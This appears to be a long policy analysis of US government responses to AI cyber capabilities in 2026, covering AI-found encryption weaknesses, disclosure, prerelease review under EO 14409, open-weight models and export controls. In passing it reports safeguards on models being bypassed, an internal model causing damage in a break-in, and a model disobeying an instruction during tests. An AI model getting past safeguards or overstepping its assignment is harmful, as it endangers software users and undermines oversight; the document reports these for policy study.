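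The result still surprised specialists, and Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan told Fortune that lattice designs without the extra structure now looked more secure. The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* also quotes Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, warning that organisations that stopped upgrading would be left with RSA, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recommended hybrids, which combine two methods so an attacker has to break both.

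Anthropic had shared drafts with the government and outside cryptographers, 21 of whom formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to examine such advances. The findings had also come up at an invitation-only meeting at MIT in November, and news of them leaked over the Thanksgiving weekend, according to *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. By then people were speculating online that AI had broken RSA.

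The Economist says Anthropic obtained the lattice results in November, after the company had reportedly stopped its cryptography research. Either one of the two dates is imprecise or the pause did not cover all of that research.

### 2 December: two messages on one day

On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat". The same day the NSA, ONCD and CISA said in a joint statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

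Both statements could be true. An attack might be available now but affordable only to a few governments, or it might affect everyone but still need years of work. The agencies said they had made their assessment "in consultation with" the companies, but did not say whether federal staff had reproduced the results.

iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* describes six steps in the NSA's accompanying guidance. The first is to list every place an organisation uses encryption. Operators should then move web connections to TLS 1.3, the newer version of the protocol that secures them, and replace old certificates and signatures. They should isolate and monitor whatever they can't upgrade.

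The guidance also told operators to remove several older methods, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies commonly use. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance did not describe these methods as broken. None of them is approved for national security systems anyway, so the list is weak evidence of what the companies found. As a stopgap, the agency suggested larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

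The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the discovery, calling it "new" and "valid" and saying it posed no immediate danger. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the centre said the discovery concerned algorithms other than those in Anthropic's lattice papers. The NSA had briefed the centre, and it is not public whether anyone there checked the mathematics, so Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* goes too far in calling the British confirmation independent.

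### 5 and 6 December: what the companies added

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published their joint statement of 5 December, which finally distinguished the two sets of findings. It said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption.

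On 6 December, Reuters cited two unnamed sources as saying that the NSA was considering three restrictions and had already shared them with AI companies. The restrictions would require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, reduce commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption algorithms, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings.

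It is unclear how much research has stopped. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, interpreted the joint statement to mean that tests were continuing, while Reuters reported a pause. Both could be right, because a company can check whether a new model is able to attack encryption without trying to turn its best result into a better attack. The statement defends such testing and doesn't mention a pause.

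### What early notice made possible

Officials could assess the findings in private, brief an ally and publish detailed guidance along with the first warning. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the upgrade the same day, which suggests that at least some of them knew the announcement was coming. Some also moved up their deadlines. The dates in the table come from the companies' statements, the Associated Press, and Matishak and Martin's account of Executive Order 14412, the order on post-quantum encryption that Trump signed in June.

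| Who | Earlier deadline | Deadline after the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027, most critical systems by the end of March |
| Federal agencies' most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | No change reported |
| Other federal systems | 2035 | No change reported |

The first row is probably the best public evidence that the discoveries are serious, because OpenAI and Anthropic know what they found and have decided to finish an expensive upgrade years early. Both also want to look responsible, so the new dates do not prove that an attack is near. Cloudflare's chief executive said he was acting on "new information" but did not say what it was.

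Most organisations can't move that fast. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Nicholas DiCola of the security company Zero Networks said organisations could not replace all their encryption "tomorrow" but could make a plan. Some are further along than the alarm suggested. Whitehouse said post-quantum methods already protected about 70% of internet traffic in Britain.

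OpenAI and Anthropic could have provided all of these benefits by giving the government a technical paper and answering questions about it, without giving it a copy of the model. The case therefore supports early reporting of dangerous findings more strongly than reserved access for federal researchers. The benefits also depended on the companies' willingness to report. If a developer had searched less thoroughly or kept quiet, officials would have had nothing to assess unless their own tests found the same weakness.

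### What went wrong in public

An unnamed US official told the Wall Street Journal on Wednesday that the NSA's warning, issued that day, was about a different discovery, not the lattice papers published on Monday, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The companies did not confirm this in writing until Saturday. Because the warning came so soon after the papers, many readers assumed that the papers had prompted it, and Infosecurity Magazine and The Free Press Journal both linked the two.

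In the meantime, specialists had to guess what had prompted the warning. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reported that Nic Carter, an investor in cryptocurrency companies, had suggested two explanations on X. Either a laboratory had found a faster way to attack the older methods on ordinary computers, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. The joint statement later made the second explanation very unlikely but did not confirm the first. DiCola thought that the rumour about RSA had prompted the warning. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

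Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared, according to Caputo and colleagues. By Saturday a US official had told people that they did not have to hoard food.

The agencies could have avoided some of this by saying on Wednesday that their warning had nothing to do with lattices and that the new standards were unaffected. The government had seen drafts of the lattice papers and had discussed with the companies what to disclose and when. Neither fact about the warning would have helped an attacker much, and both came out three days later anyway. The NSA may have been in a hurry, since VandeHei reports that it issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected.

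### What a standing federal team could have added

The Cryptography Incident Review Group checked the harmless findings, and its members could explain publicly why nobody needed to panic. No outside group has said that it checked the secret findings. A federal team with the right clearances could have checked them without relying on the companies' own assessment.

The team could try the attack on short keys, which are easy to break, then on longer ones, and record how fast the cost rises. In a hypothetical example, an attack on a 500-bit key costs $10. If each extra 100 bits multiplied the cost by ten, breaking a 2,000-bit key would cost $10 quadrillion, which nobody could pay. If each extra 100 bits only doubled the cost, breaking the same key would cost about $328,000, which many criminal groups could afford. The team therefore needs to measure how the cost grows before it can call a threat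 distant or urgent. For an attack that exists only as a proof, the team would have to check the reasoning line by line and estimate the cost on paper.

The team could also give the same problem to weaker models, including ones that anyone can download, without hinting at the answer. If one of them found the weakness, officials would know that an adversary could find it without stealing anything. If they all failed after a few attempts, that would be mildly reassuring, although they might still succeed with many more.

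The NSA may have done all of this in secret. To judge whether a standing team would have improved the response, outsiders would need to know:

- when each company first reported its findings, and whether it gave officials a paper, the working attack or access to the model;
- whether federal staff reproduced the results, and how long that took;
- whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses;
- whether federal reviewers had tested the same models and missed what the companies found.

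What the case shows about prerelease review depends mostly on whether government reviewers had the models early and what they found. If they had the models for weeks and missed the weaknesses, they may need to add mathematical research to their hacking tests. If they never had the models, the case provides little evidence about how good their tests are. If they also found the weaknesses, it would be the best evidence so far that the government can catch such problems itself.

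### Time for defenders, or facts for everyone else

The main reason to withhold the details is that a weakness in an encryption method remains until every user replaces the method, whereas a software maker can fix a faulty program by sending out a new version. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish replacing theirs. If OpenAI or Anthropic published a working attack now, criminals and foreign governments could use it against everyone who had not yet switched. Spies could also start decrypting messages they have already stored. Philip Reiner, who runs the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that data adversaries had already stolen was now "on an even tighter clock".

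But secrecy makes it hard for defenders to set priorities. A hospital with money for one project this year may have to choose between replacing its encryption and patching software that criminals are already attacking. It can't choose sensibly without knowing which encryption methods are weak, roughly what an attack would cost, and whether a longer key would keep it safe for five months or five years. Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking the work for mistakes.

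The history of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking technique, offers a precedent for both arguments. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped IBM design the US government's standard cipher, revealed that his team had known of the technique in 1974 and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics did not publish it until about 1990. The secrecy worked well for users of IBM's cipher, because its designers had strengthened it against the attack, but badly for people who built other ciphers without knowing the danger. Researchers later used the technique to break FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987.

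Withholding the method makes sense for now, but withholding the name of the affected algorithm is harder to defend. Most of the older public-key encryption on the internet relies on RSA, elliptic curves or the related Diffie-Hellman method. An attacker with a capable model can try all three, so naming the affected one would save the attacker some effort, but millions of defenders would learn what to replace first. The case for silence is stronger if the weakness affects only an unusual version of one method, because naming that version would show attackers where to look. Officials could at least set a date for releasing more details, so that the delay does not become permanent. They would also have to make sure that the NSA wasn't keeping the weakness secret to use it.

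### Would slowing the research help?

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies cite this argument in their joint statement and add that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Discussing the lattice papers, Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack encryption, because it earns trust by surviving those attacks.

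The events of 2026 mostly support Goldwasser. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so the discoveries probably did not depend on one brilliant researcher or a lucky run. Others with similar models could find them too. A pause would also stop useful work on the replacements. The lattice papers tested the standards that the government wants everyone to adopt, and it is much better to learn about a problem with them now than after the switch is complete.

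A short pause could still help if American companies are well ahead and adversaries would otherwise steal their results. Intelligence officials described this danger of theft to VandeHei, and Goldwasser's argument does not fully address it, because someone who steals a discovery needs neither the model nor the skill to make it. The pause would help only if organisations used the time to upgrade. A six-month delay would cover all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's new schedule but only a small part of the federal government's.

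Giving the NSA a first look would hinder research the least of the restrictions Reuters described, provided the agency had to respond by a fixed date. Requiring clearances would hinder it more. The US government generally grants them only to citizens, and cryptography is an international field, so the rule could exclude many of the people best able to check a result. Limits on commercial users could also stop a bank's security staff from testing the encryption they are about to install.

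## Which models does the review reach, and which does it leave out?

The White House order covers models based on their cyber capability, as measured by the classified benchmark, and lets the agencies set the threshold. That threshold is also secret, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

People who attended briefings on the August framework told Axios that a covered frontier model is closed (its developer keeps the parameters private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. They had seen no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the review would focus on top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost ones. The published order contains none of these limits.

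The term "state-of-the-art" could also make the threshold for review rise as models improve. Suppose officials set the threshold at the hacking ability that Mythos Preview had in April 2026. If the threshold stayed fixed, it would cover any later model that reached that level, including cheap ones. If officials instead compared each model with the best one at the time, a model with the same ability might need a review in April and be exempt by October. Defenders would have had six months to prepare by then, but the model could do just as much damage to anyone who had not prepared.

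### Capability or computing power

President Biden's 2023 order on AI instead set thresholds based on training computation. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, though the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in EO 14409 resemble those in the older order.

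A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The usual method is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses per token and the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the 2023 limit.

A compute threshold is easy to apply, and it covers large models before anyone knows what they can do. But it also covers large models that are useless for hacking, and it misses models that gain hacking skill with little extra compute. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (noze, *GLM-5.3*). In post-training, a developer trains the base model further on chosen kinds of task. In one set of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of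 the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If post-training added 5% to the 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the example, the total would still be under the limit.

A capability threshold would catch that improvement, but only after someone had tested the model. A policy could combine the two thresholds, using computing power to determine which developers must notify the government and test results to determine which models need a full review. EO 14409 has no notification step, so it depends on developers to come forward.

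### Cheaper models that have learned to hack

In June, Simon Mattias Koser told R&D World that a small model could not really do cybersecurity work on its own, and that the order would come to include small models if that changed. By August, mid-priced models, at least, had improved. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW of models such as xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2. Models of this class had struggled with moderately complex tasks six months earlier, but could now mostly finish them. They are also cheap enough to run many times, and Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, said that with the extra time they "leapfrog the big frontier model".

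UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. With the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it cost an estimated $46 and $1.19 respectively. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed 97% of the time. But cheap repeated runs help only if the model is good enough to succeed occasionally, not if it always gets stuck at the same step. DeepSeek's model did worse on this network than a second-tier Anthropic model seven months older.

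Officials have reasons to leave these models out. Reviewers are scarce, and a cheap model seldom has an ability they have not already seen in a more expensive one. An exemption also spares small companies a process designed for large ones, although some of them told Fortune they feared customers would prefer models that looked "government-approved". A quick automated check would be a reasonable compromise. Ten runs at $85 each would cost $850 in computing, which CAISI could afford.

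### Open-weight models

The order does not mention open-weight models. The August framework reportedly excludes them and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. According to SmarterX, Reuters reported that Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron would not be tested, and Bloomberg reported that Chinese open models also appeared to be exempt.

This exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a prerelease review. UK AISI points out that once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can no longer ban users or withdraw the model. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. Officials can keep a promise not to restrict open models after release and still test them beforehand. A short wait is also practical. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters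 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

GLM-5.3 is also the best evidence that the gap matters. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, but other testers also found the model capable. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed three of the testing company Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar assessment. GLM-5.3 therefore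 seems close to Mythos Preview at building single exploits and well behind the newest closed models at long attacks. In separate tests, it reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, so some of its scores may overstate its skill.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a current product, Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of its Firefox repairs before the updated browser reaches users. The researchers gave the model this code and up to 48 hours. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. A similar effort against Chrome failed.

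Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, makes the strongest case that the danger is manageable. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters, he saw little public evidence of new harm and concluded that even an open-weight Mythos in April would have been more or less fine, with more attacks but no sudden break. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), written after a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely keeps to that view but admits to being nervous. He points out that an attacker using the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page. Open models also have benefits. A hospital, for example, can run one without sending its data to anyone, and no supplier can switch it off.

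These are good arguments against banning open models, but not against testing them. A voluntary review would leave the developer free to publish and would give software makers some warning. American open-weight developers should at least be able to ask for one.

### What defenders could do with six or seven months

Measurements suggest that a useful gap remains between open-weight and closed models, although Tom Uren argued in June 2026, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models had made the dispute over restricting Mythos pointless. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October 2026. The estimate rests on an index that Epoch AI first built from about fifteen benchmarks, most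 of which test how well a model builds exploits, so it is less informative about long attacks on networks.

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model on 1 January. The government uses its full 30 days, and selected partners then have the model for 13 days, as they did with GPT-5.6. If open-weight developers reach the same level six to seven months after 1 January, the calendar looks like this:

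| Period | Who can use this level of ability | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 January | Developer and federal reviewers | Reviewers report the flaws they find to software makers |
| 31 January to 12 February | Trusted partners as well | Software makers search their own code and write patches |
| 13 February to the end of June or July | Customers, with safeguards | Other organisations install patches, check their networks and replace equipment that no longer gets updates |
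| From July or August | Anyone, through an open-weight model | Everyone deals with attacks on whatever is still unpatched |

The review takes up between a sixth and a seventh of the interval. A well-staffed software maker can do a lot in a month. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But most of the patches still have to reach hospitals, banks and town councils, which would have only the four and a half to five and a half months after the public release. Whether those organisations use that time matters more than whether the review lasts 20 days or 30.

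The calendar assumes that open-weight developers make progress on their own. If they depend on copying the closed model's answers, they can't start until customers have it, so the review and preview would delay their models by 43 days. In practice, they probably make progress both ways.

Other estimates leave less time, so a plan that needs seven months is too slow. The Straits Times reports that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. With that lag, an equivalent open model would arrive on 1 May, 11 weeks after the public release. UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that put the lag at 5.7 months.

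Attackers can exploit an individual flaw much sooner. GLM-5.3's fastest Firefox attack took 12 hours, while Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and to move them from test versions to the public version faster. Software makers can do both without a frontier model or the government's help.

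### Foreign models

EO 14409 does not limit the review to American developers, so a French company could in principle ask for one. Chinese companies are unlikely to do so. A source told Axios that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the framework misses them both because they are open-weight and because they are Chinese. Criminals can get them as easily as anyone else. In June, the month GLM-5.2 was released, a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get past the model's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

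CAISI partly fills the gap by testing foreign models once they are public, which requires no one's permission. It also tests for risks other than hacking, and found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, roughly three weeks after the parameters came out, and attackers had access to the model during that time too. Z.ai had publicly announced its two-week delay, so CAISI could have used that notice to prepare.

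Voluntary review is ill-suited to Chinese models, but its failure to reach them is no reason to drop it for American ones. It does put closed American models at a disadvantage if they alone must wait, since a month's delay gives foreign models a month to gain on them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost".

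### Models that stay inside the company

The 30 days run up to a planned release to trusted partners, so a model that the company intends to keep for itself has no review date, although the company may still ask for an assessment. The White House also accepted the companies' request to continue A/B testing during development without interference, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, which cites Politico. In an A/B test, a developer compares two versions of a product, often by giving them to different groups of users.

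This gap matters because, in 2026, an internal research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face break-in, and unreleased models found the encryption weaknesses. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expects companies to keep more of their strongest models private, either because releasing them would be too dangerous or because the companies want to use them to speed up their own research. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), he urges the NSA to include such models whether or not the company plans to release them.

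Developers can reply that outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, and that an internal model may change every few days. Constant reviews would slow research and spread copies of sensitive parameters. Officials could instead examine a model once, when the company first lets it work across its own systems or gives it internet access, because that is when a mistake can reach other people.

### Updates, tools and specialised versions

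The order also has no rule for changes after release, when a developer updates a covered model, connects it to new tools or trains a specialised version. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners in the spring, and the order does not specify whether a version such as GPT-6 Cyber needs its own review.

Large gains in cyber capability can come without a new model. Lyptus Research estimated that with a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks that take an expert 3.1 hours, and that with ten million, it could complete tasks that take 10.5 hours. In an Anthropic experiment described by CyberScoop, AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared information found 266, using about four times as many tokens. Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cyber services to the government, argues in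 *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) that the risk comes from the whole system, including the model's tools and how much it may do unsupervised. The Lyptus and Anthropic results support that view.

Companies adjust their products too often for a full review each time. If reviewers tested the original model without safeguards, a security version that only refuses fewer requests has no new capabilities for them to test, but further training on hacking tasks can add skill. A developer could rerun a fixed, unclassified set of tests after each substantial change and notify the government if the score rose by a set amount. A rise of 200 points on CAISI's scale, for example, would roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task.

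### Cyber only, or other dangers too?

The Congressional Research Service sees EO 14409's focus on cyber capabilities as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards protecting AI and other systems from attack. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not meet the order's threshold. OpenAI restricted its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, in April because of biosecurity concerns.

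A narrow review has practical advantages. Hacking tests give fairly clear results within a month, the NSA understands them, and reviewers can turn what they find into patches. The NSA has no comparable expertise in disease. Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is even harder to test for. Semafor's columnist argues that no company or agency can settle the worst fears about it, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start. A review that tried to certify a model as safe in every respect would probably be slow and might reassure people more than it should.

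Theo Bearman, a colleague of O'Brien's, wants the threshold to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research without human help. Otherwise, he argues in the institute's response, the government may not see those risks before they cause harm. Biology is the most urgent of these. Nobody can patch the human body the way Mozilla patches Firefox, so society depends more on the model's safeguards and on who gets access. Some models already have poor safeguards. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

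The review could cover more risks without giving the NSA a larger role. CAISI already has agreements that let it test for biological risk. If it had enough money and biologists for the work, the order could treat a serious biological finding as grounds for early access and a choice of trusted partners. Loss of control is too broad to judge in 30 days, but after the Hugging Face break-in, a cyber review should at least check whether a model stays within its assignment when a forbidden method would be faster.

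## Can the government delay or restrict a release?

Officials delayed or restricted several releases in 2026, although EO 14409, which set up the reviews, gives them no power to do so. A developer can refuse a review, or release its model on the tenth day of one, without violating the order. Officials have instead relied on export law, government contracts and requests that companies find hard to refuse.

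The order's closing clauses leave room for the government to delay or restrict a release. The order says only that its section on frontier models should not be read as allowing compulsory licensing, and it preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer cannot sue on the basis of the order if officials treat a voluntary review as compulsory.

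Even a voluntary process met strong resistance. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of five companies to a signing ceremony for the executive order in May, then shelved the order after a few last-minute calls. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected by phone hours before the ceremony, according to Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, and Trump said the next morning that the order "gets in the way" of leading China. He signed a version on 2 June. Ten days later, his Commerce Department used an older law to force two models off the market.

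### The June export controls

In a letter of 12 June, Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

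The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's account that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws (MeriTalk, *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*). Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because neither side published the test.

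Commerce backed down in stages, first letting about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifting the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). He also announced on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, but the White House insists that it does not approve models. Commerce can still withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

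### Could existing law compel a test?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce regularly sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted foreigners of every nationality.

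It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's parameters fit this definition fairly well, but customers send questions and get answers without ever receiving the parameters. Commerce has long treated similar cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

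The government could argue that foreign users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein sees a better argument in the possibility that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed for cyberattacks. That would justify a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

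The courts may not settle the matter soon. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

Even if the controls were lawful, they would not directly compel a test, but Commerce could refuse a licence until the developer let officials examine the model. A company with foreign customers and staff would find that hard to resist. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since inspectors can track chips by serial number but cannot track copies of software. That argument is good for open-weight models but weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, which the developer can shut off. Anthropic switched off both of its models within hours.

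The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, is an even less certain basis for compulsory testing. President Biden used its information-gathering powers to require companies to report on training and safety tests. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act during a dispute over military use. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, he probably meant the part that can force companies to accept contracts. Another Lawfare analysis concludes that the president would struggle to find a clear basis in the act for compulsory vetting of a model with little direct connection to a specific defence effort. Biden's precedent is stronger support for demanding a company's own test results than for demanding the model.

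Trump had not invoked the act by July, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). When Hegseth made his threat, the act had been extended through September 2026, so using it after that would require another extension from Congress.

### Contracts and research money

The government can also decide whose products it buys. In February, Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Lawfare argues that the designation went beyond what the law allows, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. In April, the Pentagon still barred the company from its contracts, but other agencies could buy from it and were negotiating for access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump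 officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

That dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not about prerelease testing, but it showed other developers the possible consequences of a quarrel with the administration. Law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the government is a significant customer for many of these companies. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* suggests that reviews may be close to compulsory in practice because refusing could damage a company's reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

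Research grants give officials much less influence over the largest developers. Insurance Journal (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at more than $900 billion in June, and a company of that size can do without a federal grant. A university laboratory or a small security company would be easier to pressure.

| Source of pressure | Legal authority | Known use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Fairly clear for a model's parameters, disputed for use over the internet | Forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June |
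| Defense Production Act | Stronger for demanding reports than for compelling tests | Hegseth threatened to use it in February |
| Ordinary purchasing | Agencies choose suppliers within procurement law | Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic |
| Classified and military contracts | The Pentagon can negotiate terms and exclude suppliers on legal grounds | Pentagon sought "any lawful use" terms and excluded Anthropic |
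| Research funding | Agencies can attach lawful conditions to grants | No publicly known use to obtain a review |

### Who chose the users in July?

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One person said that future releases through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official replied that government testing was voluntary and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models.

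*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) and Quartz (2026) repeated the story, but both relied on CNBC, so neither independently confirms it. The most doubtful part is the claim, attributed to one person, that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access. EO 14409 gives the Gold Eagle clearinghouse a role in repairing software flaws, not in choosing partners.

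Other evidence supports the broader claim that the government can delay or restrict a release. Axios reported that officials approved the first GPT-5.6 partners one by one, which OpenAI had not expected. Commerce had also decided which organisations could resume using Mythos 5. According to Mondaq, the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing on 30 April.

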